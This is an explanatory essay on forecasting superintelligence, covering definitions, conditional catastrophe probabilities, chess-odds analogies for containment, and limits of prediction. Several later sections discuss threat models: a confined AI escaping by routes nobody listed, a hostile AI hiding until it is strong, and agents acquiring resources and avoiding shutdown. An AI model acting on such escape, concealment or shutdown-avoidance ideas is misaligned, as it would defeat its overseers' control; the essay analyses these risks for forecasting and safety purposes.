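# Forecasting what machines much smarter than humans would bring, and how confident such forecasts can be

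## What superintelligence means and how to state a forecast about it

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, from scientific research and planning to persuasion and programming, not just in one field such as chess. Nobody has built one, and researchers, company heads and officials make unusually conflicting forecasts about what would follow if somebody did. Some people expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, while others expect advanced AI to change the world no faster than electricity or the internet did. People on both sides often speak with great confidence, although neither can point to an earlier case.

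Some of this disagreement concerns facts that are hard to know, but much of it comes from loose wording. Forecasters use "superintelligence" to mean different things, leave out dates and conditions, and combine several questions into one. A prediction this loose can never turn out false, so it is useless to anyone who has to act on it.

### How much smarter a machine has to be

The lower landmark is human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define it as an AI system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first such system will already be superhuman at many things, because current models are. AGI in this sense would be unlike an average person, because its best abilities would have surpassed every human's long before its weakest reached the median.

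The classic definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. The comparison is with individual people. By his definition, companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, even though they can do things no single person can, because they are not intellects and they do many things worse than one brain does, such as holding a real-time conversation.

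Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. A group of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 person-years of work, and the machine would have to do better in about a year. The experts may use only the technology and textbooks of 2010, because a group with unlimited tools could first build a superintelligence and then let it solve the problem, so no machine would ever qualify. Millions of copies of one model may count as a single system. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) went further and wrote of systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole".

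A machine that is much better than the best living experts in practically every field, from chemistry to law, but cannot match the output of a large drug company is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but not by the stricter one from Genewein and colleagues. Any system that meets the stricter definition also meets Bostrom's, so a forecaster who gives Bostrom's version a 50% chance by some date can give the stricter version at most 50%. A system that meets the stricter definition is probably more dangerous, because a machine that outperforms whole research fields could do more harm than one that outperforms their best members. The looser definition therefore tends to raise the probability that superintelligence arrives and lower the probability of disaster if it does. Two people who expect the same future can report very different numbers for both because they use different definitions.

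A forecast date can depend heavily on how the milestone is defined and how the question is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND that language models drafted and people checked, reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 and of "full automation of labor" by 2116. The review attributes the 69-year gap partly to economics, since it takes full automation to require deployment as well as capability, but it also lists the gap as an effect of how the survey asked the question. If the wording explains much of the gap, neither date deserves much trust. The review also gives two definitions of high-level machine intelligence, machines that outperform humans at every task and machines that carry out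 most professions at least as well as a typical human. The second is a far lower bar, so 2047 can hardly be the right date for both. The forecasting website Metaculus, whose criteria for AGI are easier to satisfy than many definitions, gave a date of about 2033 in early 2026.

A forecast also has to specify which stage it is about. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, then is widely used in products, and then visibly changes economies or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. After American factories began to adopt electricity, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so that delay is a weak guide to how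 long AI's economic effects will take to appear.

People are using "superintelligence" more loosely in 2026. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017, last changed 30 September 2026) uses the term for the US standards institute's everyday work on AI testing, guidelines and standards. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* objects to the same loose usage in industry. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that when the definition changes, so does what people see as progress. Anyone who reads that superintelligence is here, or nearly here, first has to check whether the writer means anything more than AI.

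The AI systems of autumn 2026 are not superintelligent by the definitions of Bostrom or of Genewein and colleagues, and their abilities are very uneven. Genewein and colleagues list what AI systems have already done at high cost: a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, and draft patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reports that an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude failed to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, but improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, calls AI abilities "spiky". In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, he says the models are already superintelligent "in many ways" in mathematics but still lack some aspects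 of common sense. Outlook India also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that models make basic errors in multi-step projects and generate false information. That report appeared in February, months before most of these mathematical results, so some of the weaknesses may have shrunk since.

### Good's machine and Vinge's wall

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind, which makes forecasts about superintelligence hard. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last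 invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first step of Good's argument is hard to dispute, since a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity by definition beats them at designing machines. But under that definition, each new design could be vastly better than the last or barely better, and could take a week or a decade. Good's own predictions were partly right. He expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading systems are neural networks. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He declined to make any guesses about the later machines, which other machines would design.

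In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded". He thought his fellow novelists had felt this first, because they met "an opaque wall across the future" when they extrapolated technology carefully. He called a mind like ours that runs faster only "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living. Strong superhumanity would differ from us in kind, and he found it hard to describe.

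Vinge still made forecasts. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and that military and economic competition would defeat any attempt to forbid it. Those claims are consistent with his view that we can't see past the wall, because they concern people before the event. But he also claimed, with some confidence, that nobody could keep such a machine confined. That is a forecast about what the machine would manage to do, so he thought a few things could be predicted even after the event.

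### Five questions in place of one

"What will happen?" mixes matters on which there is evidence with matters that may be beyond anyone's reach. Five narrower questions keep them apart:

1. Will anyone build a superintelligence, and by when?
2. How far above humans will it be? A machine somewhat better than the best scientists and one that outperforms every research field together would pose different problems.
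3. How fast will it get there from human level? Months would leave governments little time to react, and decades would leave a lot.
4. What will it aim at? Good's remark about docility belongs here. Ability alone does not settle what a system tries to do.
5. What will follow for people? This depends on the other four and also on what people do in response.

A forecaster can be confident about one of these questions and unsure about another. For example, someone may think it nearly certain that a company will build a superintelligence this century but have no idea how long it will take to get there from human-level AI. Someone who gives a single number for "how AI will go" has answered all five questions, often without realizing it.

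Each answer also needs a threshold, a date and a way to tell afterwards who was right. Outlook India reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", but no event could show that sentence to be false. A testable version might read: by the end of 2030, at least one AI system will outperform the best human specialist in nine out of ten listed fields, in the judgment of a panel that two named institutions appoint in advance. This wording is clumsy, and testable criteria have another drawback. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting websites have to pick criteria someone can verify, and that these are narrower than what people mean by AGI and therefore easier to meet, which probably pulls the websites' dates forward. The DeepMind definition captures what people worry about, but testing it would require putting 20,000 experts on one problem for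 ten years to provide the comparison, which nobody is going to do.

### Two probabilities of catastrophe

The costliest omission is the condition. Let B be the event that someone builds a superintelligence by the end of 2050. Let C be the event that this system causes human extinction, or a catastrophe of similar size, within ten years of its completion. Suppose a forecaster thinks B has a 40% chance and thinks that C has a 25% chance if B happens. The second figure is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given another, and its symbol is P(C | B). Since C cannot happen without B, the unconditional probability is

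P(C) = P(B) × P(C | B) = 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10.

This forecaster could honestly give either 10% or 25% as a "p(doom)", the popular name for a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A colleague who gives B an 80% chance, and C only a 12.5% chance if B happens, also arrives at 10% overall, but the first forecaster thinks a finished superintelligence would be twice as dangerous as the colleague does. A government deciding whether to permit the project needs the conditional figure, while a person who wants to know how likely this disaster is overall needs the unconditional one. If a laboratory announces that it has finished such a system, the first forecaster's 10% rises to 25%, although nobody has learned anything new about how the machine will behave.

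Public statements seldom make the distinction. NDTV headlined another report on Turner "1 in 3 chance AI will kill humanity in 10 years". This is better than most because it gives an event, a probability and a deadline, but readers can't tell how much of the remaining two in three reflects hope that a superintelligence would be safe and how much reflects doubt that one will exist by then. In Turner's case the doubt may be small, since he also thinks superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away.

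Conditional forecasts are also useful for policy. Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change that figure. They recommend asking how the forecast would change under different investments, strategies or diplomatic choices.

### What the numbers mean

For a die, a probability can describe how often a number comes up in many throws. History happens only once, so a probability of catastrophe is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects the event given the available evidence. Believing something at 25% means being indifferent between a prize if the event happens and the same prize if a ball drawn blindly from an urn of 25 red and 75 white balls is red. Degrees of belief are personal, but they still have to follow the rules of probability. If C can happen only when B does, a person who gives 40%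 to B and 25% to C given B must give 10% to C. Stating 30% for C would be a mistake, whatever the truth about AI.

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely will happen. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because a 70% chance of rain is compatible with both rain and sunshine. Judging calibration takes many settled forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues note that experts necessarily lack such a track record on AGI. The Metaculus community has been well calibrated on questions that have already closed, but the review warns that skill on short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented events. A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. For example, someone who forecasts a city's average chance of rain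 every day will be well calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

A starting probability usually comes from a reference class, which is a set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. For superintelligence, the starting probability depends heavily on the choice of class, and calculation can't settle that choice. If superintelligence belongs with new technologies such as electricity and the smartphone, the starting probability of human extinction is close to zero, because no technology has yet caused it. Vinge's favorite comparison was the rise of humankind among the animals, which went badly for many other species. A third class, past predictions of imminent thinking machines, gives reason to doubt the forecast dates.

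People who have considered these questions still disagree widely, and their views fall into roughly three groups. Some are confident of catastrophe, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who hold that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Others, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, are confident that AI will be a "normal technology", with large effects that arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. A third group spreads its probability widely across both outcomes and many in between. Genewein and colleagues are close to this view when they urge forecasters to use a range of models and revise them often.

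In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) separate "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, from "skeptics", who do not. They argue that the two camps disagree more about history and the course of technological change than about technical facts. By this definition, a person who expects extinction and a person who expects paradise are both transformationalists. These two people may agree on whether someone will build a superintelligence, how capable it will become and how soon, and disagree only about its goals.

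## Sort what can be predicted about a smarter agent from what cannot

Vinge could distrust our models and still make forecasts, because people can often predict that an agent (anything that chooses its actions to bring about a goal) will reach its goal without being able to predict which actions it will take. When the agent is smarter than the person predicting, this is called Vingean uncertainty, after him.

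### Knowing the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what he expects to see if he believes that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays better chess than an ordinary grandmaster. He is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, and in any position he would guess the same move for both, the one that looks best to him. The belief changes only his forecast of the result, by making him think Kasparov is more likely to win. It has content because that forecast could turn out to be wrong.

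His everyday example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but he is nearly certain it will reach the airport, and would be just as certain if the friend lived in another part of town. He only has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the streets.

Chess ratings put numbers on this. Under the Elo system, which rates players by their results, the weaker player's expected score per game is

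E = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)),

where the gap is the difference in rating, a win counts 1 and a draw counts 0.5. With a gap of 1,600 points, E is 1/(1 + 10^4), or about 0.0001. The weaker player can expect one point from 10,000 games. Now suppose this player tries to guess each of the engine's moves just before it comes, and is right 40% of the time. In a 40-move game that makes 16 correct guesses on average, but the chance of getting all 40 right is 0.4^40, roughly 1 in 10^16 if the guesses are independent. The player is almost certain to know the winner and almost certain to get the game wrong.

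The formula is only a rough guide when the rating gap is very large. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal puts his own rating at about 1,100 and calculates a 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating the engine Stockfish 14. He thinks the true figure is probably much lower, about his chance of stumbling on a bug in the program. Stockfish is the expected winner on either estimate.

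Not knowing the moves doesn't by itself justify any confidence about the result. Yudkowsky contrasts the champion with a machine that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities a weak player assigns to the champion's possible moves. The weak player's forecast for each move is the same for both opponents, but the machine is easy to beat. Suppose the weak player gives a total of 5% in every position to moves that look like blunders, in case one of them has a point that only a champion would see. The champion will normally play such a move only if it does have a point, so seeing one is bad news for the weak player. The machine plays one whenever it is drawn, which is good news for the weak player and has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95^40) of happening at least once in 40 moves.

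*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a web page by Yudkowsky and Soares for If Anyone Builds It, explains how an agent's success can be predictable even when its actions are not. The rules of chess settle the result of every possible sequence of moves, but nobody can work through all the sequences, so people's beliefs about the result don't come only from their beliefs about each move. The page argues that, for AI in general, a smarter system's actions are harder to predict, but it is easier to predict that the system will reach the outcome it was steering toward.

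A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that intelligence is not the only thing whose results can be predicted without predicting its actions. A thermostat set to 20°C will keep a room at 20°C, although nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The objection is correct, but confidence in either prediction depends on prior knowledge. Engineers know how a thermostat works, and chess players know Kasparov's record. The first superintelligence would have no record at that level of ability, and its developers might not understand how it worked.

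### What the unpredictability proof covers

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which actions a superintelligence will take, even if its final goals are known. It is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
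3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The step from the second line to the third needs a qualification. Anyone who runs a copy of Stockfish with the same settings on the same hardware can usually predict its moves without being a strong player. This is little help to a forecaster, because running a copy of a superintelligence to see what it will do requires building one first.

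The larger limit is that the proof rules out only exact prediction of every decision. A person could still predict many individual decisions, such as the recapture of a queen, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. The proof also doesn't rule out predicting features that all the possible decisions share. A novice who has no idea what Stockfish will play next can still be sure that the move will be legal. Safety might be one of those shared features, so Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever doesn't follow. Whether anyone could show that all of a real system's possible decisions are safe is a much harder question.

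In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues published another impossibility proof, which shows that no method can tell, for every AI and every input, whether the AI is safe. Imagine an AI that runs whatever program it receives and starts hurting people if that program ever stops. A method that could always tell whether this AI is safe could also tell whether any given program ever stops, and computer scientists have long known that no method can do that. But Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that, by the same reasoning, no general method can tell whether a program behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. They can because they only have to check the program they wrote.

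Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that even a single highly intelligent system may be impossible to check. They assume that no such system can know for certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. A method for predicting whether its behavior will be safe would have to be simpler than the system. The system could then run the method on itself and learn the answer early, which contradicts the assumption. They admit that the assumption rests on intuition. It also concerns only certainty, and forecasters can be confident without being certain, just as people who haven't decided what to cook tonight can be confident that it won't be poisonous.

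### Four conditions behind the chess forecast

The forecast that Stockfish will beat a novice depends on a known goal, fixed rules, a game decided by skill, and a starting position that isn't hopeless for the engine. Any of these conditions can be missing outside chess.

We know Stockfish's goal because programmers wrote it in. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone will know a very capable AI's goal in this way. If a "goal" is only a summary of what a system tends to do, as when people say that rabbits want carrots because they eat them, a forecaster has to predict the behavior before naming the goal. If the goal is something the system acquired in training, good behavior in training may not reveal it. Their example is a robot that learns to find the red square in a maze. If it were let out into the world with red paint, it might start painting the ground, because it had actually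 learned to prefer red ground. Writing the goal in by hand would solve the problem, but they consider this a fantasy for the kinds of system most likely to lead to AGI.

They overstate the circularity. People infer goals from past behavior all the time and use them to predict what happens next, as Yudkowsky does with the friend who is driving. But the inference gets weaker the more the new situation differs from the old ones, and a system that has just gained far more power than it had in training is in a very new situation.

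A novice can use the rules of chess to determine every move the engine can make, when the game is over and who has won. The laws of physics are also fixed, and they support some forecasts. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thinks people can at least rule out some futures on physical grounds. However, people know the laws of physics incompletely, and governments can change their own laws as events unfold. The real world also has no defined end at which the result is scored.

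Skill decides almost every chess game between players of very unequal strength, but many contests leave more to luck. If a coin toss settled half of all games and skill settled the rest, a player who would otherwise expect 0.9999 points per game would expect about 0.75. Some things, such as the weather a month ahead, may be impossible to predict, however skilled the forecaster. But titotal lists features of real conflicts that chess lacks, including secret information, new technology and betrayal, and thinks they all favor the smarter side.

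### How large a handicap skill can overcome

Chess players have long evened out unequal games by giving "odds", meaning that the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. These games give forecasters a rare measurement of how much material makes up for a given gap in skill. titotal played Stockfish 14 at several odds. When the engine started without its queen, he won nine games out of ten, mainly by trading pieces at every chance, because even trades increased his relative advantage. A queen counts 9 points, so he began with 39 points of material against 30, an advantage of 30%. Once the knights and bishops were gone, he had 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%. He won about half his games when the engine lacked two bishops, and needed around 50 games to get his first win when it lacked a rook. He concluded that there will always be some imbalance of resources that no intelligence can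 overcome.

Stockfish, though, was a poor test of what intelligence can do from a bad position, because it looks for the best move against strong replies and doesn't specifically try to set traps for a weak player. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) describes how the ordinary version of Leela, another chess engine, played worse as more pieces were missing, and how it seemed to evaluate positions as if missing bishops were still on the board. The team then trained versions specifically for odds games, using a model of how people play.

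The handicap that had looked decisive against one engine was not decisive against Leela. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a person needs to be nearly as strong as an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in blitz (games of a few minutes) against a Leela without a queen. titotal is more than a thousand rating points below that level. Blitz favors the machine, so this is not an exact comparison with his games.

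The best evidence comes from games against strong, named opponents. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers a prize contest in which the engine started without its queen and the human without a knight. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) announced a slow match of eight games, and *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), a forum discussion, records the outcome.

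| Handicap for the engine | Time for the human | Human side | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2,700 at blitz | Xiong won 20–14 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | Engine won 14–2 | Kaufman |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | Engine won 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players, rated 1,900 to 2,463 | Engine won 18, drew 8, lost 5 | Leela Chess Zero |
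| Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | Benjamin won the match | *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* |

Several other grandmasters tried the queen-for-knight contest, but Xiong was the only titled player to finish it with a plus score. From the Jerusalem games, the Leela team estimates that slow play is worth about 600 rating points to a strong human with an extra rook. It estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2,400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2,600 with an extra knight. The world's top players should therefore still beat Leela comfortably with an extra rook if they have time to think. They would have to be careful, because nobody in Jerusalem won a game with an accuracy score below 97%, measured against Stockfish's preferred moves.

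Most of these accounts come from the engine's own team, including Kaufman. Online records of ordinary games probably overstate the engine's strength too. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop playing once they win regularly, and that they move too fast because Leela does. The Jerusalem event avoids much of this because the players were competing for prize money and had plenty of time, but it lasted only one day.

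titotal is right that a large enough head start beats skill. His games could not show how large it has to be, because the answer depended on the engine's training and on how long the human had to think. The same goes for people who hope to contain a superintelligence through superior resources. They may well have enough, but they can't find out how much is enough by practicing against a weaker machine or one with different training.

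titotal acknowledges that nobody knows what would correspond to a queen in a conflict with an AI. He mentions the world's combined armed forces and the machine's dependence on people for electricity and servers, which would be an enormous handicap. A reader of his post replied that a hostile AI wouldn't reveal itself when it was weakest. If that is right, the balance of power that matters is the one when the conflict comes into the open, and the machine would have some control over when that happens.

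### Getting what it wants, when nobody knows what that is

Even if a superintelligence met every other condition and was sure to reach its goal, a forecaster who didn't know the goal would still know very little about the future. Similarly, a passenger in a stranger's car can be confident that a skilled driver will reach the destination without knowing where it is.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the machine's goal includes human welfare, and assumes for now that every other goal turns out badly for people. If the machine has a 60% chance of achieving its goal, the chance of a good outcome is 0.30 × 0.60, or 18%. If it becomes able to succeed 99% of the time, that chance rises to just under 30%, and no further gain in ability can raise it above 30%. Greater intelligence makes the machine more likely to achieve its goal, but the forecaster can't use it to predict what that goal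 is.

One response is to look at the people who will build the first superintelligence. Yampolskiy quotes a comment by Bostrom, who suggested that forecasters could work out which values the most influential people are likely to hold when it arrives, and expect the world to settle into whatever state best satisfies one of them. This assumes that builders can give a machine the values they intend, which the example of the robot with the red paint puts in doubt.

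A more general response is that many different goals call for similar means. This idea is called instrumental convergence, where an instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else. Proving theorems, producing steel and curing malaria have little in common, but an AI with any of these goals would get more done with more computers and energy, and would fail if somebody switched it off too early. A forecaster can therefore expect an agent to acquire resources and avoid being shut down without knowing which of these goals it has. Yampolskiy quotes an example of the reverse, in which people recognize means that an agent has already chosen. People who found a well-designed alien machine could recognize superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity was for.

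This partly supports the assumption that other goals would turn out badly, because people also need energy and materials and may want to switch the machine off. Yampolskiy goes much further and claims that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, which reduce to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible. That can't be true of every goal. An agent whose only aim is to switch itself off needs only enough intelligence to do that, and an agent that has to fetch one cup of coffee by noon gains very little from owning a power station. The argument is strongest for goals with no upper limit, where more resources always help.

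Whether an agent seeks power also depends on which actions it considers. Stockfish would win more often with better hardware, but it never tries to get any, because its search covers only moves on the board. An agent that needs resources may buy them rather than take them, depending on how strong it is compared with everyone else. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect pressure toward acquiring power, but how much harm that pressure would do depends on the agent's goal and on what opposes it.

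### Options nobody has listed

A chess novice at least knows which moves exist. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) considers agents whose options we don't fully know. An agent is cognitively uncontainable for us when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds and can't say precisely what it can and can't do. Superior intelligence is the classic cause, but a program less capable than a person overall may still surprise people by searching through possibilities they find hard to think about.

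In what Yudkowsky calls strong uncontainability, the agent knows facts that we don't, so we wouldn't recognize its solution even if we saw it. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might understand a plan to run cold river water over its surfaces. They wouldn't recognize a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work.

This is a serious problem for any forecast that depends on a complete list of routes. Suppose engineers list ten ways a confined AI could escape and reduce the chance of each to 1%. If the list is complete and the ten are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. If there is also a 30% chance that the system finds a way that isn't on the list, the total rises to 1 − 0.99^10 × 0.70, or about 37%, and further work on the ten known routes can never bring it below 30%.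 Most of the risk then comes from unlisted routes, and engineers can't work out how large that risk is by studying the list.

The estimate has to come from other evidence, such as how often earlier lists proved incomplete. Yampolskiy quotes arguments on both sides. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the options available in the twentieth, although their brains were the same, and there is no obvious reason to think our generation is the first to know all the relevant facts. Surprises seem especially likely in human psychology, which is complicated and poorly understood. But we understand some fields well enough to set firm limits. Chemists, for example, can be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents.

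Being unable to list all of an agent's options doesn't prove that a winning option exists. A forecaster who says "it will find a way we haven't thought of" needs a reason to believe there is a way, and claiming "we have blocked every way" requires a reason to believe the list is complete. Uncontainability should lower confidence in a safety case built on such a list, but it can't make escape certain.

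It may be easier to shrink the set of options than to list them all. titotal did this by trading pieces, since a board with fewer pieces has fewer traps, and the players who beat Leela in Jerusalem also simplified into winning endgames. If the options are reduced far enough, intelligence no longer gives an advantage, and even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. But Yudkowsky adds that every game and every computer is part of the real world, which is far more complicated. Knowing the basic strategy would no longer be enough if a tic-tac-toe program could turn its circuits into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

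## Estimate how far above human level a machine could be

Extra intelligence is useless at tic-tac-toe and very useful at chess. The two games differ in headroom, which is how much better than the best humans it is possible to be at a given task. People who find forecasts about superintelligence overblown often say that a machine smarter than us would be only slightly smarter. They may mean any of three things:

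- The first system to pass human level will be only a little better than the system before it.
- Ability has a ceiling, and the best humans are already close to it.
- Ability can go much higher, but the extra ability will make little practical difference.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Cars, for example, improved in small steps and still became much faster than horses.

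### Small steps and the human range

Chess provides the best case for small steps. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts collected data on how long machines took to cross the human range, the span of ability on a task from the weakest to the strongest human performer. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* reports her finding that chess programs took about fifty years. If that range covers roughly 2,000 Elo points, the programs gained about 40 points a year, and each year's program would score only 56% on average against the previous year's. At that pace, the first program to beat a world champion would be only slightly better than programs the champion could still beat.

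Yudkowsky thinks the range of human intelligence is narrow. In Alexander's account, he says that the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is trivial compared with the immense gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, by objective measures such as the number of neurons or the amount of evolution required, though people imagine the two gaps as about equal. A machine that reached a mouse's level in 2020 and a chimpanzee's in 2030 might then reach an ordinary person's on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

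Go seems to support him. In 1997 the best program beat an 11-year-old who had given it a large head start. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. However, Grace's data show that Go programs had been improving fairly steadily before AlphaGo, so the sudden jump covered only the top of the range.

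Grace explains how people can differ a lot in ability even though their brains are nearly identical. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them slowly, so some people's brains will always work less well than others'. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't show that the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. If she is right, the differences between people are very weak evidence of how hard it is to build something smarter than all of them.

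Alexander thinks this leaves too much unexplained, since the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person still looks far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. He tries several ways to reconcile the two views:

- **Brains aren't built for chess.** He imagines a child whose powerful gaming computer is locked so that it only runs Minecraft, and who has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Weak chess players may be using their brains in this roundabout way, while strong players have access to more of the underlying power. But brains are well suited to driving, and when he wrote, self-driving cars had spent a long time somewhere between the worst and the best human drivers.
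- **Machines have uneven abilities.** A program may be far above us at some parts of a task and far below us at others, so that its overall result falls within the human range. Alexander finds it surprising that this happens so often. A commenter replied that people only stage contests between humans and computers when both have a chance, and nobody holds a contest in compiling spreadsheets.
- **The human range really is enormous.** In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters, a spread almost as large as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's, which is at most 500. Alexander treats brain size as very weak evidence.

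If the range of human intelligence is enormous, machines would need a long time to cross it, but they might also be able to go far beyond it. Evolution produced humans from apelike ancestors quickly by its own standards. If that short period brought a huge gain in intelligence, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compares this with the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen.

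Uneven ability best describes the AI systems of 2026, and it weakens the claim about small steps. Suppose an AI has ten separate abilities that all improve steadily, and one of them passes human level each year from 2025 to 2034. In 2034 the last ability has just reached human level, while the others have been ahead for between one and nine years. The average lead across all ten is four and a half years of progress. The first system to match people at everything would therefore be far ahead of them at most things, even though no ability improved suddenly.

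### How fast machines crossed one range in mathematics

Some recent crossings have taken much less than fifty years. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43.

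The two sets are not identical, and Epoch's corrections dealt with errors in 42% of the problems across the whole benchmark. But faulty questions can't explain most of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect solver would have scored 58%.

The result is less useful for estimating how far machines are above us. Mathematicians wrote these problems and knew the answers, so a model that scores 100% has shown only that it can solve what some specialist could already solve. Open problems are a better test of this because nobody has solved them. Paul Erdős, one of the most productive mathematicians of the twentieth century, left hundreds of them, and AI solved 2 out of 68 in a run with a fixed budget.

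AI solved only two of those 68 problems, or 3%, though that is more than people had solved. The budget may partly explain the low score, because some of AI's most striking mathematical results have been very expensive to produce. Together, the two tests suggest that AI has caught up with specialists on problems they can solve but has only begun to solve problems they can't.

### Whether ability stops near human level

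In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, technology writer Kevin Kelly argues for a limit on intelligence close to human level. He writes that every physical quantity we know of, including temperature and speed, is finite, so intelligence probably is too. He adds that nobody has shown its limit to be far above us, and asks why we couldn't already be at it.

Even if intelligence has a finite limit, that limit could be far above human level. The temperature at the center of the Sun is finite, for example, but at about 15 million °C it is far above the human body's 37°C. It would also be a strange coincidence if evolution had reached the limit with a brain that has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues for ceilings in some fields, but also finds it "a bit suspicious" to assume that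 humans are close to the maximum.

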